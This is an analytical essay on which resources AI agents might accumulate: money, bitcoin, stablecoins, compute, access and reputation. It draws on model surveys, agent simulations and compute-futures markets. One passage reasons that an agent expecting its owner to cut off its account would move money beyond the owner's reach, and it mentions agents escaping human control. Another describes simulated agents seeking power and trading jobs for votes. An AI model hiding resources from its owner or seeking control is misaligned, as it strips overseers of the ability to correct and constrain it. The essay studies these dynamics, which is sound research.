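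Money is also less useful to an agent than to its owner because some sellers refuse to deal with agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines is blocking agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site.

Bank money and dollar stablecoins lose value slowly and fairly predictably. With 3% inflation and no interest, they buy about 3% less after a year. Deposit insurance adds protection for bank money if the bank fails. Bitcoin has a fixed maximum supply, so its supporters expect it to hold its value over decades, but it fell by about three quarters between November 2021 and November 2022. An agent that put a year's server rent into bitcoin at the start of that fall could have paid for only about three months by the end.

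All three transfer easily once the agent has them. Bank money is harder to receive, because banks check their customers' identities and an AI agent can't qualify as a customer in its own right. An agent can create a new key without such a check. But keys and AI agents are both easy to copy. If ten copies of an agent know the same key, they share one balance and any of them can empty it. An agent that sells its key can also keep a copy, so the buyer has to move the money to a new key immediately.

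The three differ most in security. A bank can freeze an account, and a court can order it to hand over the money. With stablecoins, the agent can hold the key itself, but this doesn't protect it from the issuer. Circle, which issues USDC, screens transfers from its agent wallets and blocks any that involve sanctioned parties. It can also freeze USDC that is already in someone's wallet, because the program that records balances includes a blacklist. It froze USDC this way in August 2022 after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hid where payments came from.

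Nobody can freeze bitcoin in this way, but thefts are also irreversible, and the holder eventually has to spend the bitcoin somewhere. Pearson argues that agents need compute, hardware and energy, which humans sell for human money through channels that the law can reach. Pearson describes wealth outside the legal system as partly trapped, since its holder can't use it to buy property or enforce a contract.

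The best money for an agent depends partly on whether it is working with its owner or against them. An agent that does what its owner wants gains little from money that is hard to freeze, and bank money has the lowest conversion cost for it. But an agent that thinks there is a 10% chance its owner will cut off its account before it can spend the money should accept a loss of up to 10% to hold the money somewhere the owner can't reach. Ordinary commercial agents and agents trying to escape human control could therefore converge on different kinds of money.

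### Which money language models choose

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, published in March 2026, is the largest direct survey of what language models would choose. The institute wrote 28 scenarios, each involving a decision about money, and gave them to 36 models. The prompt cast each model as an autonomous economic agent but suggested no currency and offered no list of answers. The institute ran every scenario nine times on every model, using three randomness settings, and collected 9,072 responses.

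| Purpose | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Bank money and cash | Compute units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping value for years | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Making payments | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Settling debts and trades | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Setting prices | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| All responses | 48.3% | 33.2% | 8.9% | 0.9% |

The remaining responses chose other digital assets or didn't fit any category. Models proposed compute units, such as GPU-hours or kilowatt-hours, 86 times, always to set prices and never to save.

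The institute stresses that about 91% of the responses it could classify preferred "digitally-native" money to traditional currency. That figure is misleading because it counts stablecoins as a rejection of traditional currency, even though a dollar stablecoin is a promise to pay dollars. For payments, stablecoins and bank money together got 58.3%.

These answers shouldn't be treated as a forecast, for several reasons. The institute promotes bitcoin, and its study concludes that policymakers should prepare for agents to demand bitcoin infrastructure. The models also had nothing at stake, since they didn't have to protect a private key, bear a loss if the price fell or find a seller who would accept their choice. Their assigned role may also have affected the answers, because an "autonomous economic agent" has more reason to choose money that no bank controls than an assistant using its user's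 card does.

The number of responses also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Asking one model the same question nine times mostly shows that the model is consistent, and changing the randomness setting moved bitcoin's share by only 0.6 percentage points. Bitcoin's share varied much more between developers, averaging 68% for Anthropic's models and 26% for OpenAI's. GPT-5.2 chose bitcoin in only 18.3% of its responses and split most of the rest almost evenly between stablecoins and bank money. Models from different developers should agree more than this if the economic situation determined the answer, so their training seems to matter a great deal.

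In the institute's results, bitcoin's share rose from 41.3% for Claude 3 Haiku to 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, then fell to 76.6% for the later Claude Opus 4.6. The institute suggests that more capable models prefer bitcoin more, but the drop for Opus 4.6 doesn't fit that trend.

Even taken at face value, the study only partly supports the liquidity hypothesis. Models mostly chose stablecoins for payments, where liquidity matters most, but for long-term saving they chose bitcoin, which is harder to spend. Their usual reasons were about durability and security, namely bitcoin's fixed supply, the ability to hold it without a bank, and its independence from institutions. These reasons make some sense for an agent that won't need its money for years, because it can wait for a good time to sell.

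The study also did not vary the models' final goals, so it can't show whether agents with different goals would converge. A better experiment would give agents different projects and a real budget, charge them real conversion costs, and record what they kept.

### Why agents in a simulated town kept their money

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, recorded what agents did with money rather than what they said about it. They put 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought things, and some ran businesses. Each had a cash wallet and a bank balance, and the program tracked every rupee.

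In one version of the experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of what a typical agent in the town had. After 311 simulated hours (13 days), 96.7% of the grant remained. Regmi and colleagues estimated the agents' marginal propensity to consume, the share of extra money they spend, in two ways. The estimate was 3.3% based on changes in wealth and 4.0% based on purchases, since agents with the grant spent about 200 rupees more than the others. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Regmi and colleagues compare them with 20–50% for human households and call the agents savers.

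The comparison with people is limited because the experiment lasted only 13 days, whereas studies of households usually follow spending for several months. If the agents had kept spending the grant at the same average rate, they would have spent about 23% of it in three months, which is within the human range. This is only an extrapolation, and people often spend much of a windfall soon after it arrives, but the experiment was too short to establish that the agents would have kept the money.

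It is also unclear whether the agents were saving in any useful sense. An agent that does nothing keeps its money, so it looks the same as a careful saver. If the grant had been a voucher that expired after a week, the same inactivity would have looked like waste.

Other results point towards inactivity. When a large increase in tourism raised business revenue 4.6-fold, owners still changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices on their menus. Agents also made thousands of calls to a tool for inviting others to talk, although 94–97% of the calls failed and the error message gave the reason. An agent that doesn't react to such errors may not react to an extra 5,000 rupees either.

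The agents may also have had little to buy. Regmi and colleagues name economic tools for actions such as buying food and paying other agents, but none for buying a house or investing in someone else's business. A person with enough to eat might keep most of a windfall in such a town.

Taking away the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the town's economy. This is some evidence against the idea that they were saving for a plan, because a plan normally needs some record of what the money is for. But the test had only six matched pairs of runs, and none of them included the grant. Changing the language model had a much larger effect, lowering median wealth by 22.9%. Regmi and colleagues tested the grant on only one model, so agents running on another model might have spent it.

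To tell saving from inaction, researchers could make wages less predictable, make borrowing cheaper or put a charge on idle balances. Each change should affect the size of a precautionary reserve, so if none of them changed what the agents held, inaction would be the likelier explanation. Researchers could also tell some agents that a valuable purchase will become available next week. An agent saving for an opportunity should buy it, while an inactive agent will probably still have its 5,000 rupees. Researchers could also try reminding agents about the money. Regmi and colleagues suggest a similar reminder for business owners who could raise wages, but they didn't test it.

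Until somebody runs such tests, the town is weak evidence that AI agents want to hold money. It more strongly suggests that we shouldn't infer an agent's motives from its bank balance.

### Would automation let money buy more?

The case for money as a convergent holding may get stronger as AI improves. Land, steel and electricity are already easy to buy, but money often fails to buy exceptional human work. Good people are scarce, and a buyer who isn't an expert may not recognise them. Many of the best also care more about their own projects than about pay. In December 1903, Samuel Langley's aircraft, which the US War Department had funded with $50,000, crashed into the Potomac River. Nine days later, the Wright brothers flew an aircraft that had cost them about $1,000.

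If AI systems could do skilled work, most of the obstacles to buying it would disappear. Once a system had proved to be a good engineer, its developer could run thousands of copies and sell their time to anyone. Buyers wouldn't have to find another engineer as good, or persuade that person to give up their own project. A fund could pay for a hundred attempts at a problem without finding a hundred founders.

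Suppose the wheat agent from the earlier example has ten independent ways to fight the disease, but money can buy only three because the others need researchers who can't be hired. If automation let money buy all ten, the average value of holding money would rise from 0.75 to 0.909, and the largest conversion loss worth accepting would rise from 33% to 45%.

This change would make money more liquid without giving it any direct uses. The machines that run the AI workers would gain direct uses, because the same chips could do a chemist's work one day and a lawyer's the next. The argument is about capital in the broad sense, including data centres as well as bank balances, so it also strengthens the case for holding compute instead of money.

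Pearson gives a reason to expect money to be less useful, even in an automated economy. If every agent is extremely capable, competition among them will lower the price of what they sell and raise the price of what they all need, such as compute. A given sum might then buy many more kinds of work but less compute to run it on.

Pearson also doubts that money serves every agent's goals as well as it serves most people's. An agent that only wanted to read Proust all day would need enough money to pay for its compute, but would have little use for more. Pearson expects most agents to want more than this, because goals that involve the outside world usually require hardware or human labour.

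A more general objection is that a lot of influence isn't for sale. Laws forbid buying votes and court rulings, and a friend's trust is worth less if someone had to pay for it. Automation might make this kind of influence more important. If both sides in a lawsuit can afford equally good AI lawyers, spending more on lawyers no longer helps either side, and the outcome depends more on the judge.

Neither money nor a stock of computer chips can legally buy a vote, so this limit on money doesn't show that agents would prefer to hold something else. Money can still pay for research, advertising and lobbying, which can influence how people vote. An agent that wanted to change a city's planning rules could buy all three, but it would still need a majority of the council to vote for the change.

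## Compute as a holding for AI agents

An AI agent needs compute to spend money, so an agent with $1 million but no compute can't buy any. Unless a person or another program pays for its compute, the agent has to secure more running time before its current time runs out.

Even an agent that prefers to keep its reserves in money has to hold a little compute. Whether it would hold much more depends on how much spare compute costs to keep and how easily the agent can sell it.

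### A resource that agents can use or sell

Most plans need compute for more than running the agent itself. An agent might use it to analyse data, test software or run copies of itself, and people will pay for any compute it doesn't use. This makes compute similar to commodity money, such as the cattle Menger described, which an owner could milk or trade.

The owner of a computer chip can use its computing time, sell that time, or sell the chip itself. Computing time can't be stored, so any time that nobody uses is lost.

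Traders don't accept compute as payment the way they once accepted cattle. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, quotes an executive who called compute "the currency of the AI age", but CME's compute contracts are priced and settled in dollars. The language models in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's survey sometimes proposed compute as a unit for prices, but they never proposed it as a form of savings.

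The wheat agent can help to show how useful compute would have to be to compete with money. Suppose its chips can do one of the three kinds of work directly, such as analysing satellite images. To pay for the other two, the agent has to sell computing time and loses a share s of the value. This is the same problem as the laboratory booking that the agent could exchange, so the chips are worth

1/2 + (1 − s)²/4

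If money loses 3% on conversion, it is worth 0.7275, and the chips are better than money only if s is below about 5%. If the chips can do two of the three kinds of work directly, the limit on s rises to about 10%. If they can do all three, the agent never has to sell them, so they are better than money however hard they are to sell.

Automation can expand the kinds of work that chips do directly, but some work will still have to wait for physical processes. A field trial of wheat takes a growing season, and an agent can't shorten it by adding chips.

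This comparison leaves out the cost of holding the chips in the meantime, which can be much larger than the conversion loss.

### Chips, hours and credit

Most AI work runs on chips called GPUs. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) gives a quote of $600,000 for a system with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, or $75,000 per GPU including its share of the networking and other equipment. As with a bank balance, an AI agent can control such equipment but can't own it.

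Chips last for years but lose value as better ones appear. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the time between generations at 18 to 24 months. The same paper notes that prices can also rise. During a 2023 shortage, the price of an H100, an older Nvidia GPU, rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000, and some buyers hoarded the chips. Those buyers held compute they didn't plan to use, but as a bet on its price rather than as something easy to exchange.

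A chip can remain useful after it has lost nearly all its resale value. *DumpsterCluster* describes running a 70-billion-parameter language model on $60 GPUs. An agent that mainly wants to keep running might therefore hold on to an old chip that would be almost worthless to an agent in need of cash.

Idle chips are expensive to keep. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) estimates the cost of a server with eight GPUs, assuming a price of $285,000, another 18% for networking and storage, and a five-year life. Adding the paper's figures for financing, operation and hosting gives about $119,000 a year before electricity, or about $1.70 per hour for each GPU, whether or not it is used. Each useful hour costs about $1.90 if the GPUs are busy 90% of the time and about $3.40 if they are busy 50% of the time.

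Under these assumptions, which are not drawn from a supplier's accounts, holding chips costs about 35% of the price of the equipment each year, compared with the 5% a year that the wheat agent gave up by holding money. An agent that uses its chips most of the time gets work from them in return, but one that keeps them for an emergency pays the yearly cost without any use of them until the emergency comes.

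An agent can hold compute without owning chips by reserving hours on someone else's. A reservation for next March keeps its value until March, then loses it hour by hour. An agent that plans to rent on demand holds money rather than compute, and is trusting that someone will have a chip available when it needs one.

Provider credit is a prepaid balance that the agent can spend on one provider's computing services. The agent doesn't have to decide in advance when to use it or on which type of chip, so credit is more flexible than a reservation. But if the credit is in dollars and the provider doubles its prices, the agent gets half as much compute. The agent may also be unable to sell the credit.

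The table applies the five tests to each form.

| Test | Chips | Reserved hours | Provider credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of direct uses | Any computation they are powerful enough for | The same, but only at the reserved time | None until the agent exchanges it for compute |
| Cost and delay of conversion | The owner has to find a buyer or a renter | The holder has to find a user before the time passes | Quick and cheap for the provider's services, difficult for anything else |
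| Durability | Years, with a falling resale price | Nothing remains after the reserved time | Until it expires or the provider closes |
| Transferability | The new owner may have to move them | Only if the provider allows it | Often impossible |
| Security | Whoever runs the building can switch them off, and a court can seize them | The provider can refuse service or end the contract | The provider can cancel the balance or change its terms |

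Chips are the best form of compute to hold overall, but they are the hardest for a software agent to get or protect. They need electricity, cooling and a network connection, and the agent can't physically move them out of danger. Reserved computing hours and computing credit are easier to buy, but both depend on one provider's willingness to keep serving the agent.

### The attempt to make compute tradable

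Compute would be much easier to sell if it had a standard form and a public price, as wheat and oil do. In August 2026, CME Group announced two futures contracts that would move compute in that direction. A futures contract fixes the price now for a transaction at a later date. One contract would track the rental price of H100 GPUs, and the other would track that of B200s, the next generation. Both would start trading on October 5 if the regulator didn't object.

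According to CME Group's *Compute Futures*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU running continuously for an average month. Traders could fix prices for months up to three years ahead. The contracts settle in cash, so traders exchange the difference between the agreed price and the later market price, and no one has to supply a GPU.

Suppose an agent will need one H100 throughout next March. It buys a March contract at $2.50 per hour, or $1,825 for the month.

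- If the rental price rises to $3.50, the agent receives $730 from the contract and pays $2,555 in rent.
- If the price falls to $2.00, it loses $365 on the contract and pays $1,460 in rent.

Either way, the month costs $1,825. But the contract protects the agent only against a change in price. If all the H100s are in use, or if no provider will serve the agent, it has $730 but no hardware to run on. The protection also works only if the agent's provider charges about the index price. The index tracks smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs and excludes the largest cloud providers.

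A successful futures market for compute could lead agents to hold less of it. An agent worried about rising prices could keep its money and buy a futures contract. It would need to reserve compute hours only if it also feared a shortage.

CME's choice of two contracts is evidence that compute isn't very interchangeable. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), an earlier plan used a common unit, an hour of an H100 running at a standard precision, and converted other chips into it at fixed rates. The final contracts track each chip separately.

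No fixed exchange rate between B200-hours and H100-hours can be right for every job. Suppose a B200 does one job twice as fast as an H100 and another four times as fast. If a B200-hour counted as three H100-hours, it would be a bad bargain for the first job and a good one for the second. Separate contracts for each chip avoid this problem but divide the buyers and sellers between two smaller markets.

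A common unit can still work within one company. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* describes a Chinese firm, DataCanvas, that already bills customers in its own "degrees of compute". The firm sets the conversion rate in the data centres it runs, so it doesn't need rival providers to agree on one.

GPUs of the same model also vary in price with their location, how they are connected and the service that comes with them. This counts against compute as a medium of exchange, because the traders in Banerjee and Maskin's model settled on the good whose quality varied least.

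### What the regulator objected to

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, gave its preliminary view in *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that compute may not yet be interchangeable, standardised or liquid enough for derivatives trading. Buyers and sellers agree most prices in private, so outsiders have little data, and a few dominant companies may be able to influence the prices that do become public.

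The CFTC quotes Federico Bandi's estimate that the computing equipment installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. But a market this large can still be illiquid if every sale requires its own negotiation, as with office buildings.

On September 21, the CFTC extended its review of CME's contracts by 45 days, to November 9, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The site's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times* and *The Information*, reports that CME agreed on November 4 to the CFTC's request for a further 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract first. Trading is now unlikely to start before early 2027.

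If the price index depends on a few short-term rentals, a trader with a large futures position might overpay for some of them to move the index, and earn back far more on the futures. Andrawes Bahou, the chief executive of Compute Desk, warned the CFTC about such indexes, though he has an interest in the matter because Compute Desk produces a rival index. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, also raised a related concern, that connected companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand.

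Compute could still become liquid despite the delay. The CFTC compares it to electricity, which buyers also can't store in large quantities, yet electricity futures have traded for decades. 金融界 reports that the trading firm Jump has formed a team to buy and sell compute contracts with its own money, which would provide the standing buyers that Menger thought made a good saleable. Compute Desk has raised $45 million, partly for technology to deliver actual compute (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). If that works, an agent could one day sell its March hours without having to find a customer itself, as it would now.

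### Selling spare hours

An owner can rent out GPUs through online marketplaces such as vast.ai, but may not find a renter. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) estimates that before people began renting the cheaper GPUs on vast.ai to mine a cryptocurrency called Pearl, only about 57% of them were in use, and the rest had no renter at the asking price.

Mining quickly took up about 37% of the supply, use rose to about 94%, and the median price rose 38%. Prices for the more powerful GPUs in data centres, which miners used less, rose 15% over the same period. The paper attributes that 15% to general demand for AI and the remaining 23 percentage points to mining. This assumes that prices for both kinds of GPU would otherwise have risen at the same rate. Prices had been stable for the previous six months, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

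Mining makes compute more liquid because the owner doesn't have to find anyone who needs a computation done. The network pays for the work in coins, which the owner can sell. This only helps while people want the coins, and data-centre GPUs were mostly too expensive for mining. An agent with spare B200 hours would probably lose much of their value by mining, while one with old, cheap chips might lose little.

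A provider may not let holders of reserved compute hours transfer their reservations. Even if it does, the resale price tends to fall as the reserved time approaches, because sellers have less time to wait for a better offer. Spare hours are also likely to be hardest to sell when demand is weak and many other holders are trying to sell theirs.

### Why the heaviest users reserve compute

Despite these drawbacks, some of the largest users of compute commit to buying it years ahead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in early November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That figure excluded another $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments. A week later, the total had risen to $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes'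 *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Of this, $70.7 billion is due within a year, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

Anthropic mostly holds claims on other companies' equipment. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

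Whether reserving makes sense depends on how likely a buyer is to need the compute and how likely it is to find some later. Let n be the chance that an agent will need a particular hour, and a the chance that it could then rent the hour on demand. The reserved hour costs r, the on-demand hour costs p, and the work done in it is worth v. If the agent can't resell, it should reserve when

r < n × [a × p + (1 − a) × v]

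The expression in square brackets is what the agent loses on average if it needs an hour it hasn't reserved. It pays p if it can find one, and loses work worth v if it can't.

Suppose a reserved hour costs $2.50, an on-demand hour costs $3, and the work is worth $10. The table gives the lowest probability of needing the hour at which reserving it is worthwhile. The last column assumes that the agent can resell an hour it doesn't need for $1.50.

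| Chance of finding an hour on demand | Without resale | With resale at $1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 67% |
| 80% | 57% | 34% |
| 50% | 38% | 20% |

If compute is always available, an agent should reserve only the hours it is nearly certain to use. The risk of a shortage is a reason to reserve much more, because an agent without a reservation could then lose $10 worth of work, not just the 50 cents it would have saved by reserving.

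If Anthropic runs short of compute, it has to limit usage, delay new customers, or look elsewhere for scarcer and perhaps more expensive compute, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. The company has already spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term compute, which it buys at higher prices when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

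An expected rise in prices is a weaker reason to reserve compute. If everyone expects GPU hours to cost more next year, sellers will already charge more to reserve them. A buyer gains on average only if it expects a larger rise than the sellers do. It may still want to fix its price, but it could do that with a futures contract instead of a reservation.

Reserving compute can also lead to large losses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while it still has to pay for the compute. If many of them left because demand for AI had fallen, other companies would probably have spare compute too, so Anthropic could resell its own only at a heavy loss.

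About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments depends on conditions or on rights to end the contract, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Such terms can help or hurt the buyer. Cape Fear Advisors describe two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, that either side can end on 90 days' notice. The first notice could come in January 2027, before much of Anthropic's longer-term capacity is ready. The security of a compute reservation depends on its contract, which Anthropic can at least enforce in court, while an AI agent may not be able to.

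Anthropic is making these commitments because it expects to use the compute, not for liquidity. It is giving up liquidity by promising future money for compute that it may be unable to resell. This is closer to the paperclip machine buying next year's steel wire today than to a trader collecting cattle to pass on.

Anthropic also sells a service that consumes compute, so its need is larger and more predictable than that of most agents. An agent with a two-hour task has no reason to sign a five-year lease. But the same calculation applies to both, and it includes resale value as well as direct use. In the table, when on-demand compute is available 80% of the time, reserving an hour is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is at least 57%. Being able to recover $1.50 from an unused hour lowers that threshold to 34%. Better markets for spare compute could therefore lead agents to reserve more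 of it, even if they all reserve it to run programs.

An agent's best reserve is likely to be a mixture of reserved GPUs and money. If it is certain to need one GPU next month and has a 40% chance of needing nine more, it should reserve the first. At the prices above, if it can't resell reserved GPUs and has an 80% chance of finding GPUs on demand, it should keep money for the other nine. If the chance of finding them on demand fell to 50%, it should reserve all ten.

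## Access and reputation, which are hard to sell

An agent may need access to other people's systems and a good reputation before it can use its money or the things it could sell. If it has reserved ten GPUs, it needs a login before the provider will start them, and it can spend its money only with sellers who will deal with it. The liquidity hypothesis nevertheless predicts that the agent would hold little access or reputation, because it usually can't sell its access and can't easily sell its reputation.

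### Agents that work through other people's accounts

Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, show how much an agent can do without money of its own. A Dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. It can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026).

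OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes how a Dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. To do this, the Dot needs permission to see the old purchase and to contact the shop on the user's behalf. These permissions are valuable, but the Dot never holds any money, because any refund goes to the user.

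Since December 2, Dots can also sign in to websites with passwords the user has saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's password manager (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). The user approves the sign-in, and the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). With 1Password, the AI model never sees the password, so it can't sell the password or use it elsewhere.

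Several parties can limit or end this access. Users can stop a Dot's tasks or disconnect an account. They can also set rules for what it may do, and OpenAI runs a separate check before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The website can also refuse to serve the Dot. Amazon asked Meta to remove it altogether from Muse, Meta's rival assistant, and later blocked Muse from shopping on its site, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*).

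A US appeals court has made it harder for websites to keep agents out by law. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had stopped Perplexity's AI tool from shopping on Amazon. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, it is the user who accesses the site, through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

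The ruling helps agents because it treats the access as belonging to the user, but this means an agent has no right to the access if the user changes their mind. The ruling also doesn't seem to have secured access in practice, since Bishop reported the block on Muse less than two weeks after the court's September decision.

### Access and reputation on the five tests

The table applies the five tests to both.

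| Test | Access | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Range of direct uses | Usually one service, but more for an email or cloud account | Any goal that needs other people's cooperation |
| Cost and delay of conversion | Immediate for the service itself, difficult for anything else | Slow through better terms on later deals, or quick by cheating |
| Durability | Until someone ends it | Years, if the agent keeps its name and people still find the record relevant |
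| Transferability | Usually only by breaking the service's terms | Only by selling the name |
| Security | The user, the agent's developer or the service can end it | Nobody can spend it for the agent, but false reports or a deleted record can destroy it |

Access is weakest on durability and security. Suppose a user, a developer and a website each independently have a 2% chance per month of ending an agent's access. The agent then has a 94% chance (0.98³) of keeping its access for one month, but only a 48% chance of keeping it for a year. Access is therefore worth nearly its full value if the agent needs it now, but less than half as a reserve for next year.

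An agent that might lose access to something should therefore use that access early to get things it can keep. Suppose the wheat agent has a temporary login to an archive of satellite images. Each image has a 5% chance of being worth $1 to it later, and there is a 50% chance the login will have stopped working by then. Downloading an image now is worth 2.5 cents on average, so the agent should download every image that costs less than that to copy and store, even though it will never use most of them.

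An agent has reason to hold access because money may be useless without it. Suppose the agent has $10,000 to spend on laboratory tests. It needs a working payment account, a customer account with the laboratory, and permission to send samples there, and it has a 90% chance of getting each. Its chance of being able to buy the tests is then 0.9³, or 73%. Making one of the three certain raises this to 81%. If the tests are worth what they cost, the increase is worth $810 to this agent, but only $81 to an agent with $1,000 to spend.

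Economists call goods like these complements: having more of one makes the other more valuable. This gives agents a reason to want access even if they can never sell it, though not necessarily the same access, because a laboratory account is of no use to an agent that plays chess. Agents might converge on the few kinds of access that they need to get many others. For example, many websites use email to confirm new customers and reset passwords, so an agent with an email account can sign up for them. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses so that users can forward messages to them.

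### Six agents and three jobs a day

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) studied agents that had both a resource they could transfer and a kind of access they couldn't store. The experiment consisted of 24 small simulated worlds, each with six language-model agents that started out identical. Half the worlds used GPT models and half used DeepSeek models.

In the standard version, every agent begins with 38 units of energy. It uses 3 units a day to stay alive and 0.08 units each time it calls its model, and it drops out permanently if its energy reaches zero. Each world runs for up to 25 days and offers three jobs a day. The jobs are cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and the program awards energy only for correct solutions. Agents can talk in public or in private, give each other energy, and stand for election as leader. Zhang and Shang didn't tell them to trade,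 cooperate or seek office.

In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents made about 23 model calls a day, which used nearly 5 units of energy. An agent without work or help would last about eight days. Solving puzzles was the only way to create new energy, so access to those jobs was very valuable.

In six of the main experiment's twelve worlds, the leader decided who got the jobs. In the other six, the agents held the same elections, but the leader had no power and the program assigned jobs at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging the Gini coefficients for jobs received and energy held. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything.

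Giving the leader real power raised this measure by 0.085. The effect was 0.122 with GPT models and 0.047 with DeepSeek models. Inequality in the number of jobs rose by only 0.020, while inequality in energy rose by 0.149. Energy inequality would rise by about that much if six agents went from equal holdings to five with 10 units each and one with 23. Some of the difference may reflect which agents dropped out, because they still counted as having zero energy.

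Leaders with the power to assign jobs gave themselves jobs more often than the random system gave jobs to leaders without that power. But when leaders had this power, jobs went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days, and the longest time an agent went without a job was 1.5 days shorter.

There is evidence for the effect on inequality, but it is weak. With three worlds for each combination of model and leader, there are 400 ways to relabel the worlds, and 10 of them would produce a difference this large by chance. The p-value is therefore 0.025, exactly the highest value that Zhang and Shang had said in advance they would accept.

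### When energy stopped mattering

Zhang and Shang then made energy symbolic in four more worlds. Agents could still see their balances and transfer energy, but running out had no consequences. All the agents survived all 25 days. They made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in four matched worlds where energy was real and the leader assigned jobs. Transfers that kept another agent alive fell from 12 to none.

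The agents continued to compete for the jobs. They held 89 contested elections, and contests were more common than in the matched worlds. Candidates promised access to jobs 36 times, and five times an agent voted for a candidate in return for a job and then received it.

The fall in transfers is compatible with the liquidity hypothesis, because a token that buys nothing isn't worth collecting even if it is easy to transfer. The contests for the power to assign jobs are harder for the hypothesis to explain. A leader couldn't save this power for later, kept it only by winning elections, and could trade it only by promising jobs for votes. Yet the agents kept competing for it after they had almost stopped using their most transferable resource.

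This is evidence that liquidity isn't the only thing that makes agents want a resource, but it is weaker than the totals suggest because the two changes came from different models. Of the 40 transfers that disappeared, 39 were in the GPT worlds, while the matched DeepSeek worlds had at most two to begin with. The number of promises rose by 27, all in the DeepSeek worlds. So neither model clearly switched from trading energy to promising jobs. But in both models' worlds, no single agent dominated the leadership as much as before, and leaders more often gave jobs to agents who had already had more than their share.

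Differences in survival also complicate the comparison. Agents in the main experiment lasted 11 days on average, so agents that lived for 25 days had more than twice as long to make promises. Agents that had dropped out also couldn't stand for election, which would make contests rarer in the worlds where energy was real.

The contests are also hard to treat as instrumental convergence. The jobs in these four worlds paid in useless energy, so access to them couldn't have helped an agent survive or buy anything. The agents may have wanted to solve the puzzles, perhaps because developers train language models to complete the tasks in front of them. If so, they valued access because it let them pursue something close to a final goal. They may also have kept holding elections because they had little else to do.

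The worlds with real energy fit instrumental convergence better, because jobs there were a means of staying alive. A direct test would be to let leaders sell jobs for energy. If they kept the powers of their office when they could sell them for a lot of energy, that would show they prefer control to energy, even though energy is the more liquid resource.

### How a record can replace money

A reputation depends on what other people know, so its value changes with the quality of their records. In *Money is Memory* (1996), the economist Narayana Kocherlakota proved that good enough records can do everything money does.

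Kocherlakota proves that in economies where nobody can commit to a future action, people can achieve with memory any allocation of goods that they can achieve with money. He defines money as fiat money in fixed supply, and memory as a person's knowledge of the full history of everyone with whom they have had direct or indirect contact.

In the salt, cloth and fish economy, for example, a fisher gives a salt maker fish for nothing, and everyone learns of it. When the fisher later meets a weaver, the weaver gives him cloth because of his record. The weaver can then get salt from a salt maker in the same way. They all get what they want without anyone storing salt or carrying a token. A trader who refuses to give gets nothing from the others afterwards. Each trader's record works like a bank balance that rises when the trader gives and falls when the trader receives.

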